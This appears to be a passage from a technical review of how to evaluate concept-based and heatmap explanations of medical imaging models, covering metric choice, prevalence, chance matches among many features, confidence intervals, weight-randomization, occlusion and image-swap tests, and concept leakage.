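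The tests covered eight settings, with models for photographs, birds and text but none for medical images. The tests also used simulated units that match a concept perfectly, for concepts present in as few as one in 10,000 inputs or as many as about half. The table gives the average share of real units whose score fell, again with the labels treated as correct.

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
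|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 98.7% | 0% | Fails extra labels |
| **Recall** | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails missing labels |
| **Accuracy** | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| **AUROC** | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails missing labels |
| **F1** | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| **IoU** | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| **Correlation** | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| **AUPRC** | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

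Correlation measures how closely activation strength follows the labels. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages of the activations and labels. AUPRC is borderline because it failed on simulated concepts present in half of the inputs. It passes every test when the unit's activation is treated as the truth, so Oikarinen and colleagues list it among the reliable measures. AUROC fails one of the tests whether the activation or the labels are treated as the truth.

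Most of the failures occur with rare concepts. Suppose a finding is present in 100 of 10,000 radiographs and a unit fires on exactly those 100. The missing-labels test removes the label from 50 of them, so precision drops from 1.00 to 0.50. But the unit does not fire on 9,900 of the 9,950 radiographs without the label, or 99.5%. AUROC is therefore 0.9975 and accuracy is 99.5%, both nearly perfect, even though the unit's name is wrong half of the time when it fires. Low precision may therefore go unnoticed in a study that reports only AUROC for a rare finding, as many radiology studies do.

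### Tests on units with a known function

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose function they already knew. Most were in a model's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. With each measure, they scored every pair of unit and name and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores close to 0.

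Correlation had the highest average score over ten settings (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87). F1 and IoU both scored 0.81, since they always rank names in the same order. Recall scored 0.80, AUROC 0.76, accuracy 0.72 and precision 0.67. AUPRC scored 0.84 with the activation as the truth but only 0.69 with the labels as the truth.

For one image classifier with 1,000 narrow classes as possible names, precision ranked the names almost perfectly (0.999). Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, each with its own unit, and the score for precision fell to 0.083, while F1 scored 0.876. AUPRC with the labels as the truth fell to 0.113, probably because a unit for a narrow class also responds weakly to related images, which is enough to rank them above unrelated ones. Radiology vocabularies also mix broad and narrow terms, such as "lung opacity" and "consolidation",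 so neither precision nor AUPRC is a safe way to choose between names.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a model of bird images, the cosine similarity score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, although the change carries no information about the concepts. The scores for correlation and the other measures did not change.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that units in the middle of a network may behave differently from those in the final layer. A doctor also can't tell from correlation how many alarms to expect or how many will be false. A reasonable compromise is to use correlation or F1 to choose a unit's name, then report both precision and recall for that name.

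### Testing mostly the strongest activations

Labelling thousands of images is expensive, so evaluators often look only at those that activate a unit most. Wesp and colleagues, for example, based each feature's name on five of its 20 most activating images. This is a sensible way to find a candidate name, but a test on such images can measure only precision, and only for the strongest activations. It leaves out images that show the concept but don't activate the unit.

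Adding some random images isn't enough to solve the problem. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a common mixture of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With this mixture, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, and its score fell for only 60% of units. Few of the random images contain a rare concept, so the sample is unlikely to include images of the concept that the unit misses.

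Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 radiographs. A radiologist checks all 100 and finds a chest drain in 80, then checks a random 100 of the 9,900 radiographs on which the unit does not fire and finds a drain in three. If only the checked radiographs are counted, recall is 80 / 83, or 0.96. But each radiograph in the random sample represents 99 of the 9,900, so the unit misses an estimated 297 drains, and estimated recall is 80 / 377, or 0.21.

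High recall on a test set that the evaluator selected by activation is a sign of this error. The evaluator can correct it by weighting each image by how many others it represents, as in this calculation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the idea by choosing images more often if the unit was strongly active and an inexpensive AI model predicted that the concept was present, then correcting for the uneven selection. This method needed roughly a thirtieth of the labels to estimate the correlation about as accurately as uniform sampling. The saving would be especially valuable in radiology, where labels come from specialists instead of crowd workers.

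Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive images need the same correction. In the balanced test that Renzulli and colleagues ran on MedSAE, two of the highest-scoring names, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.70, described normal chest radiographs. Suppose a feature with one of these names fires on 1% of all radiographs, and the name fits 70% of the active ones and 30% of the inactive ones. In 10,000 radiographs, the name would fit 70 on which the feature fires and 2,970 on which it doesn't. The feature's precision would be 0.70 (70 of 100), but its recall would be 0.02 (70 of 3,040).

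### Prevalence

Precision changes with the share of images that have the finding, even if the detector stays the same. In the formula below, recall is the detector's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate, or 1 minus specificity, is how often the detector fires on images without the finding.

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows results for a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, tested on 10,000 radiographs. The last column gives the F1 score of a detector that reports the concept in every image.

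| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 | F1 if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| **10%** | 900 | 450 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| **2%** | 180 | 490 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| **0.5%** | 45 | 498 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A study with a balanced test set could correctly report a precision of 0.95, but in a clinic where 2% of patients have the finding, almost three out of four of the same detector's detections would be false. F1 would fall too, so it isn't comparable between datasets, despite its good results on the missing-labels and extra-labels tests.

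*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checked this effect on measured data from outside medicine. One detector had a precision of 1.000 in a pool with only positive cases and 0.910 in a pool with 82% positives. In a third pool, with only 10.5% positives, its precision was 0.183. Someone who treated precision as a property of the detector might have expected 0.955, the average of the first two values. The formula predicted 0.177, although it had the advantage of using the detector's measured recall in the third pool.

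Medical test sets often have far more disease than a clinic would see. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025), 89.4% of the test patients had the finding, and precision was 0.968. Answering "yes" for everyone would have given a precision of 0.894. At the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 0.284 if only 10% of patients had the finding. The same calculation in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) gives biopsy recommendations a precision of 95% if 70% of nodules are malignant, but 29% if only 5% are.

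These conversions assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may not. A balanced test set might contain only advanced disease and completely healthy chests, whereas a clinic also sees early disease and many other abnormalities that could trigger false alarms. If the clinic has enough images, testing on them is therefore better than converting.

When a clinic can't supply enough positive cases, evaluators can collect extra ones and restore the realistic ratio when calculating the score. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, which reports a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. Their test set had 23,176 images without such changes and 3,232 with them. They calculated the scores 1,000 times, each time drawing a small sample of the positive images so that negatives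 outnumbered positives by 100 to 1. Eleven teams took part, and several of their methods separated the two groups well overall, but most methods had low precision.

At that ratio, a detector with 90% recall needs a false alarm rate of 0.9% or less for at least half of its alarms to be correct. The specificity of 0.95 in the earlier example means a false alarm rate of 5%, more than five times that limit.

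The extreme case is a test set with only positive images, such as MS-CXR. False positives are impossible, so precision is always 1, and a detector that always answers "yes" also has perfect recall and F1. An evaluator who tests a concept detector on MS-CXR therefore needs to add negatives, ideally including some that are easily mistaken for positives, such as radiographs with a feeding tube for a chest drain detector.

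### Choosing the best of many features

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, and some will match a rare finding by chance. Nakka's mammography autoencoder has 16,384 features. Suppose each one fires on 10 random images out of 1,000, and a concept is present in 10 of the same images. The features then contain no information about the concept.

The number of images that a feature shares with the concept determines both scores. Because the feature fires on 10 images and the concept is present in 10, sharing *k* images gives a precision and a recall of *k*/10. The probability of sharing exactly *k* images is:

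P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × C(990, 10 − *k*) / C(1000, 10)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The first term is the number of ways to choose *k* of the images with the concept, and the second is the number of ways to choose the feature's other images from the 990 without the concept. Multiplying each probability by 16,384 gives the expected number of features.

| Shared images | Precision and recall | Probability | Expected features |
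|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.904 | 14,811 |
| **1** | 0.1 | 0.092 | 1,510 |
| **2** | 0.2 | 0.0038 | 62 |
| **3** | 0.3 | 0.000082 | 1.4 |
| **4** | 0.4 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

About 64 features reach 0.2, and one or two reach 0.3. The average precision of a random feature is 0.01, so an evaluator who reported the best feature without mentioning the search would seem to have found one 30 times better than chance. If the evaluator searched for 22 equally rare findings, about 30 matches would reach 0.3.

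Scoring the chosen feature on images from other patients corrects this, because its expected precision there is 0.01 again. If the evaluator rescored all 64 features that had reached 0.2 by luck, using a second set of 1,000 images, there would be about a one in four chance that any of them reached 0.2 again. A larger matching set also helps. With 10,000 images and the same rates, the best random feature would reach a precision of only about 0.07.

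Real features don't fire independently or equally often, so this formula is only a rough guide to the scores that chance can produce. Shuffling the labels among patients and repeating the whole search gives a better estimate, because it keeps the features' actual firing patterns. Another option is to run the search on an untrained autoencoder. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching scores of untrained autoencoders rose steadily as the number of features increased from 128 to 4,096, so they subtract the untrained score before comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

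Partly random autoencoders are an even stricter baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on language models, fixing some components at or near random values and training the rest. They scored 0.87 for how well automatic descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of whether small groups of features could identify known concepts, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively. A radiology study that reported only the fully trained scores would make training seem to contribute much more than it did.

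A search for the feature that best matches a finding always returns one, even if the autoencoder has learned no feature for that finding. Autoencoders are most likely to lack features for rare findings. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Klotz and colleagues searched for a feature matching purple underparts, a rare trait in their bird images, but none of the four images that most activated the best match showed the trait.

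An average over features also depends on which features are selected. Wesp and colleagues tested names for the 100 features that responded most consistently to similar images, so one model's success rate of 83 out of 100 probably overstates how well names fit its other features.

### Cut-offs chosen on the test images

The same kind of luck can affect F1 through the choice of cut-off. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test images show a finding. At one cut-off, the detector flags 12 images, six of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.55. At a slightly lower cut-off, it flags one more image, which happens to show the finding, and F1 rises to 0.61. If an evaluator tries many cut-offs on these images and reports the best F1, that result partly reflects chance in how the detector scored a few images.

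If a paper uses a different cut-off for each concept and does not mention separate development images, the cut-offs may have been tuned on the test images. Choosing them on images from other patients avoids this, preferably with a prevalence close to that of the test set. A cut-off that gives the best F1 on a balanced set will usually be too low for a rare finding, because false alarms matter more when most images are negative. A fixed rule, such as counting any activation above zero, avoids tuning but may suit some units badly.

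Jaspers and colleagues reported precision at the cut-off that gives 90% recall. This makes the comparison between detectors fair, since they all find the same share of cases. But finding that cut-off requires the test labels. A clinic has to set the cut-off in advance, and recall on its own patients could be higher or lower than 90%.

### Averaging over concepts or over cases

Suppose an explanation system has two detectors. Pleural effusion is present in 400 images, and its detector fires on 400, 360 of them correctly. Pneumothorax is present in 10 images, and its detector fires on 10, two of them correctly.

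| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleural effusion** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Pneumothorax** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average over concepts (macro)** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **All cases pooled (micro)** | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The pooled average hides the failure on pneumothorax because almost all the cases are effusions. The macro average shows the failure, but it gives a concept with 10 cases as much weight as one with 400. The pooled average is closer to what a doctor would experience across all findings, while the macro average is better for judging whether detection works across the whole vocabulary of concepts. A study should also list the results for each concept, because a reader cannot recover them from either average.

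Macro averages also depend on how the evaluator treats a detector that never fires. Its precision is 0 divided by 0, which some software counts as 0 and some evaluators leave out of the average. If two detectors had a mean precision of 0.55 and a third never fired, the mean would be 0.37 under the first rule and 0.55 under the second. A study should state which rule it used and how many detectors were affected.

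### Confidence intervals for rare findings

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, examined confidence intervals across 24 medical imaging tasks with 19 models for each type of task. A reliable interval required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and task, and macro averages required more cases than micro averages.

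The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on how many images have the finding, however large the dataset is. If a detector finds 12 of the 18 cases of pneumothorax in the VinDr-CXR test set, its recall is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.84. Another detector with a measured recall of 0.50 could easily be just as good. Halving the width of the interval would take about 72 cases, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

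That interval uses Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The Wald interval, the simplest textbook method, can be badly misleading. If the detector found all 18 cases, the Wald interval would be 1.00 to 1.00, as if there were no uncertainty, while Wilson's would be 0.82 to 1.00. For measures that are not simple proportions, such as F1, evaluators can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test set.

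All of these methods assume that cases are independent, but a detector that misses a drain in one radiograph is likely to miss it again in others of the same patient. Treating those radiographs as separate cases makes the confidence interval too narrow, so the evaluator should resample patients instead of images.

A precision estimate becomes less certain when an evaluator converts it to a lower prevalence. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 comes from only 100 negative images, five of which caused false alarms. The confidence interval for specificity is 0.89 to 0.98. With a recall of 0.90 and a prevalence of 2%, precision could range from 0.14 to 0.46, even if recall were known exactly. Studies of rare findings therefore need many negative images as well as enough positive ones.

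### Concepts that don't match the unit

A low score may mean that the unit detects a different category from the one the label describes. Klotz and colleagues describe a label for birds with orange upperparts. Three of the four birds that most activated the matching units were orange but didn't have the label, because the colour was on their underparts. The units seem to have represented orange plumage in general. In radiology, a unit that detected every pleural effusion would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.50 for "right-sided pleural effusion" if half of the effusions were on the right.

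High recall with low precision suggests that a unit's name is too narrow, though ordinary false alarms produce the same scores. High precision with low recall suggests that the name is too broad or that the concept is spread over several units. A unit can also respond to two unrelated things, such as pleural effusions and pacemakers. Either name alone will then have low precision, and only "pleural effusion or pacemaker" will fit.

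An evaluator can tell a badly named unit from an unreliable one by scoring it against broader and narrower concepts and looking at the images behind the errors. If nearly all the false alarms show left-sided effusions, that suggests the name is wrong. If they have nothing in common, the unit is probably unreliable. Missing labels can also produce false alarms, so a radiologist should check a sample of them. An evaluator who renames the unit needs to test the new name on new images, because the old ones were used to choose it.

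### Figures to report

The four counts for each concept are the most useful figures, because readers can use them to calculate precision, recall, F1 and specificity, and to recalculate precision for a different prevalence. The example below is for a unit named "chest drain", which has the same sensitivity and specificity as the detector in the prevalence table.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| **Reference** | Radiologists' labels; precision divides by images on which the unit fires |
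| **Test set** | 10,000 radiographs, one per patient, not used for matching |
| **Counts** | 180 correct alarms, 490 false alarms, 20 misses, 9,310 correct silences |
| **Prevalence** | 2% in the test set; 2% expected in the clinic |
| **Precision, with 95% interval** | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| **Recall, with 95% interval** | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.93) |
| **Always answering "yes"** | Precision 0.02, recall 1.00 |
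| **Search** | Best F1 among 16,384 features on 8,000 other radiographs |
| **Best F1 in that search** | 0.43; 0.07 after shuffling the labels |
| **Cut-off** | Any activation above zero, fixed before the test |
| **Broader concept, "any tube or line"** | Present in 1,000 images; precision 0.75, recall 0.50 |

The unit carries some information about drains, since its F1 in the search is far above the shuffled result. But its F1 on the test set is 0.41 for "chest drain" and 0.60 for "any tube or line", so the broader name probably describes it better. An explanation that listed "chest drain" every time this unit fired would be wrong almost three times out of four.

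## Testing whether the model uses what the explanation shows

A chest drain detector with perfect precision and recall might have no effect on the diagnosis, and a heatmap that matches a radiologist's outline might mark pixels that the classifier ignored. Evaluators can test for both problems without knowing the correct explanation by changing the model's weights, the image or a concept score and checking whether the explanation or the diagnosis changes as it should.

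### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. In a *weight randomization* test, the evaluator replaces the learned weights with random numbers, makes a new heatmap for the same image and compares it with the original heatmap. If the two look alike, the original heatmap mostly reflects the image and not the model.

Arun and colleagues ran this test on the eight heatmap methods they had scored against outlines of pneumothorax and boxes around pneumonia. They randomized an InceptionV3 network layer by layer, starting nearest the output. They compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. As a baseline, they measured the similarity between the trained network's maps for different images, using 50 random pairs. A method passed if the fully randomized network's maps were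 less similar to the originals than the maps in these pairs were to each other.

Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two passed on both datasets. The other five methods failed on pneumothorax, and two of those five also failed on pneumonia. One of the two was XRAI, which had located both diseases best. XRAI divides each image into regions of similar pixels, whose borders depend on the image and not on the classifier's weights, and this probably explains both results. Diseased tissue often looks different from its surroundings, so a map made of such regions can fit a lesion well whatever the classifier has learned.

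Randomizing a model's weights can also show how little a localization score depends on training. For pneumonia, two of the methods located the disease significantly better with random weights than with trained ones, and two others did about equally well with either.

The test also changes how to interpret consistency between models. When Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice, XRAI's pneumothorax maps were the most alike, with a similarity of 0.643 compared with 0.176 for the least consistent method. This consistency isn't necessarily an advantage, because a method that largely ignores the weights will also produce similar maps.

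In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues found the opposite combination in Grad-CAM, which passed the randomization test although it had located findings much less accurately than radiologists did. After they randomized the final classification layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the vision transformer). The correlations stayed low when they also randomized the network's last block (−0.006 and 0.154). A heatmap method can therefore depend on the weights without locating disease well, and vice versa.

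Passing the randomization test rules out only explanations that ignore the model. Reversing every Grad-CAM map, so that the hottest cells became the coldest, would not change the correlation between the maps from the trained and randomized models. The reversed maps would therefore pass too, even though they would highlight the cells that contributed least. Failing the test is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because an untrained network still preserves some of the image's structure. Even a good method might therefore produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomization.

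### Covering part of the image

A more direct approach is to remove what the explanation marks and see whether the model's output changes. In a *deletion test*, the evaluator blanks out the pixels the explanation ranks highest, in steps, and records the model's score after each step. In an *occlusion test*, the evaluator covers a single region, such as a box.

Both tests need a control, because covering any part of a radiograph can change the score. Suppose a classifier's pneumothorax score falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when the evaluator covers the marked region, but only to 0.80 when the evaluator covers a region of equal size elsewhere. Covering the marked region lowers the score by 0.40 more, so the score probably depends on something inside it. The test does not identify what that is, so if the region contains both air and a drain, the score could depend on either.

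A classifier may use a region even if covering it lowers the score only slightly. For example, if a classifier gives a high score whenever it detects air or a drain, and an image shows both, covering only one of them changes the score little.

The main objection to these tests is that covered radiographs look unlike the training data, so the score may change because of the cover. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so a black rectangle at the edge of the lung might resemble a pneumothorax. Blurring the region or filling it with grey avoids that problem but creates other unusual images. Poolpol and colleagues found on breast MRI that the choice of cover can change which heatmap method ranks best.

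One reply is to retrain the model on altered images. The evaluator covers the 10% of pixels that the explanation marks as most important in every training and test image, trains a new network on the covered images and measures its accuracy. The evaluator then repeats this with a random 10% covered. Both networks are trained on covered images, so unfamiliarity can't explain why accuracy falls further when the marked pixels are missing. If it does fall further, those pixels must have contained information about the diagnosis that the network could not get from the rest of the image.

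However, retraining produces a different model. If the original classifier used only the air and the evaluator covers the air, the new network can learn to use the drain. Accuracy might then hardly fall, making a correct heatmap look wrong. The shape of the cover can also reveal the diagnosis. If a heatmap traces an enlarged heart, the cover will be large and heart-shaped, and the new network can learn to recognize it. Retraining therefore measures what information remains in the images, not what the original model used. It also takes a lot of computation, because each combination of heatmap method and share of covered pixels needs its own network.

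### Swapping the radiograph

An evaluator can substitute another patient's radiograph instead of covering part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions, keeping each question the same. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present. The answer was yes for all 452 of those from MS-CXR, and for 650 of the 1,400 from MIMIC-CXR. The other 696 questions asked whether a sentence from a report, often with a deliberate error, described the radiograph correctly.

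Five of the systems were vision-language models, which received the radiograph and the question. Two language models received only the question, as a control. The last system, RAD-DINO, received only the radiograph. It converts each image into 768 numbers, which a simple classifier for each finding uses as input.

For each question about a finding, Lotfinia and colleagues made two swaps:

- In the *same-label swap*, the new radiograph has the same label for the finding. For example, they replace one pneumothorax with another patient's pneumothorax.
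- In the *opposite-label swap*, the new radiograph has the opposite label. They replace the pneumothorax with a radiograph labelled as having none.

They then looked at the questions a system originally answered correctly. A system that uses the finding should keep its answer after the same-label swap and change it after the opposite-label swap. The difference between the two rates of change measures image use. It is zero for any system that gives the same answer whatever the image, and it equals the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1 on the replacement radiographs.

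| System | Input | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAD-DINO** | Image | 72.2%* | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | Both | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | Both | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | Both | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| **Mistral-Small-4-119B** | Both | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
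| **LLaVA-Med-7B** | Both | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| **MedGemma-27B-text** | Text | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-7B** | Text | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

*Results marked with an asterisk cover only the 1,852 questions about findings. The difference for Gemma-4-26B covers only questions the model answered after both swaps, so it is not an exact subtraction.

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, received every radiograph and answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. The top four systems clearly used the image, yet they kept 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers after the finding changed from present to absent or the reverse. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from another hospital's collection, CheXpert.

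### What accuracy had hidden

Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of these differences. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored higher over all the questions than two systems that received the radiographs. On the MS-CXR questions it scored 91.8%, 4.5 percentage points higher than Gemma-4-26B on the questions both answered. It did this by answering yes to 93% of all questions about findings, and yes was the correct answer to every MS-CXR question.

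Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes this advantage. The text-only model scored 49.4% on the questions about findings, no better than guessing. On the 1,976 questions that require the image, Gemma-4-26B beat it by 10.4 percentage points, Qwen3-VL-32B by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by 4.6. Balanced accuracy can therefore reveal a model that ignores the image, but only if the test includes enough positive and negative cases. The swaps also show how often individual correct answers depended on the image.

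Removing the radiograph is less informative than swapping it. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image either answered no to questions about findings or gave no answer. Their accuracy then depended only on how often no was the correct answer. The swap avoids this because the model still receives a real radiograph.

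A model's confidence did not show whether it used the image either. For all four systems that used the image, average confidence was lower for correct answers that changed when the relevant region was covered than for those that stayed the same. For Gemma-4-26B, the averages were 97.9% and 99.7%, respectively.

But the swaps cannot show that a model uses the right part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement radiographs only on the finding in question, so other findings, devices and the patient's position could change too. A classifier that relied entirely on chest drains would change many of its pneumothorax answers, because drains are much more common in patients with the condition. Restricting the test to radiographs taken from the same view left differences of 16.1 to 33.5 for the four systems, so the view can't account for the whole effect. To control for chest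 drains, an evaluator could also match the replacements on whether a drain is present.

The four systems' use of the image also varied by finding, which an average over all findings would hide. They changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation after the opposite-label swap, but three of them changed only 2% to 6% on atelectasis.

### Covering the region that a radiologist marked

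To test where the evidence was, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the radiologists' boxes in the 452 MS-CXR cases with black rectangles. In two other tests, they covered an equal area in the farthest corner of the image and an area at a comparable anatomical position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed.

| System | Box covered | Corner covered | Comparable area covered | Extra changes, box against comparable area |
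|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| **RAD-DINO** | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

Covering a corner of the image is too easy a control for most of these systems. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 17.5% of its answers when the box was covered, but it also changed 13.5% when a comparable mirrored area was covered, so most of its changes may have little to do with the finding. The difference is 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 8.0. The mirrored area can be too strict a control, however, because edema often affects both lungs and covering that area may also hide some of the disease.

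The three vision-language models kept most of their correct answers when the box was covered. This isn't necessarily a fault, because radiologists can often answer from the rest of the image too. Two radiologists also read 100 positive cases with the box covered. In those cases, the models changed 21% to 28% of their correct answers, while one radiologist changed 13% and the other 38%.

An evaluator could also run the occlusion test without a radiologist's outline, by covering the area that a heatmap marks and using the same controls. This would show whether the model needs what the explanation displays, while covering the radiologist's box shows whether it needs the evidence that an expert would cite.

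### Changing a concept score

A concept bottleneck model diagnoses only from its scores for named findings, called concepts, so the evaluator can change a concept's score and rerun the last stage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes this from editing the image until the concept detector's output changes. Changing the score tests the link between concept and diagnosis, whereas editing the image also tests the detector. A linear probe is harder to test because the model never calculates the probe's score, so the evaluator has to change the model's activations instead.

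*Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a simple version of the test, which sets every concept score above a cut-off to zero. With the lowest cut-off, 0.1, the area under the curve for the diagnosis fell from 86.7% to 70.2%, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%. The diagnosis clearly depends on these scores, but the model's design makes that nearly certain. The result would be much the same if the concept names were wrong, because setting a score to zero removes whatever information it contains.

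*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether concept scores are related to their names. It raises the scores of the concepts labelled as present in an image, then repeats the procedure with shuffled labels as a control. Shuffling keeps the number of concepts per image and the overall frequency of each concept, but breaks the link between labels and scores. If the true labels improve the predictions more than the shuffled ones, the scores are probably related to their names.

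Evaluators should also separate the effect of changing concept scores from the effect of further training. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that a bottleneck model's accuracy on 1,000 chest radiographs rose from 57% to 59% after an intervention. The intervention included both adjusting the weights of misleading concepts and fine-tuning, so the gain of about 20 radiographs may partly come from the extra training.

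### How an accurate concept can leak

A concept score can be perfectly accurate and still carry information unrelated to its name. Suppose a bottleneck model must diagnose pneumothorax from a single concept, "pleural effusion". Half of the patients have a pneumothorax, and effusion is equally common in patients with and without one, so it doesn't help with the diagnosis. During training, however, the model has learned to raise the score slightly when it detects a chest drain.

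| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| **Effusion present** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Effusion absent** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector has 100% precision and recall for effusion. But the last stage receives the exact score, and a score of 0.9 or 0.3 means the patient has a drain. If 60% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain and 10% of the others do, the model can diagnose 75% of patients correctly, compared with at most 50% if it received the true effusion labels.

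An explanation for one of these patients might read "pleural effusion: 0.9". A radiologist would confirm that the effusion is there and have no reason to suspect that the drain had determined the diagnosis. If the radiologist corrected the score to exactly 1, the score would no longer carry information about the drain, and the diagnosis might get worse.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a clinical example of leakage. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Because no concept represents the spread, training encourages the model to encode that information in the scores for the other concepts. Two common causes of leakage are an incomplete list of concepts and too little weight on concept accuracy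 during training.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best accuracy with true concepts, or 0 if this is negative

In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The measure can miss leakage in a model that predicts its concepts badly, because the errors lower its accuracy while the leaked information raises it.

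Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately using *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

leakage = (information in the predicted score about the diagnosis − information in the true concept) / total uncertainty about the diagnosis

Negative values again count as 0. In the example, the two possible diagnoses are equally likely before the score is known, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a drain reduces this to an average of 0.79 bits. The predicted score therefore contains 0.21 bits of information about the diagnosis and the true concept contains none, so leakage is 0.21.

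Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the diagnosis from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the predicted scores. If the second does better, the scores contain information about the diagnosis that the true concepts don't. On artificial data, the estimates of leakage mostly fell when the researchers reduced it, but they also depended on the type of classifier and were occasionally negative, which an amount of information can't be.

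Another way to detect leakage is to check the concepts that should carry little information about the diagnosis. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, rank the concepts by how closely their true labels follow the diagnosis and start with the least related. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the diagnosis much better than the true labels do, the scores are leaking information about it.

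These measures can distinguish between models that have the same ordinary scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of shapes, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no task accuracy, while the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on the true concepts. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between their leakage score and such losses ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest for photographs of skin lesions, the only medical images tested, so the score may be less reliable in medicine.

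A loss of accuracy after corrections is good evidence of leakage, but a model's scores can leak without any loss. Parisini and colleagues point out that some models are given corrected concepts during training and so learn to handle corrections even though their scores leak.

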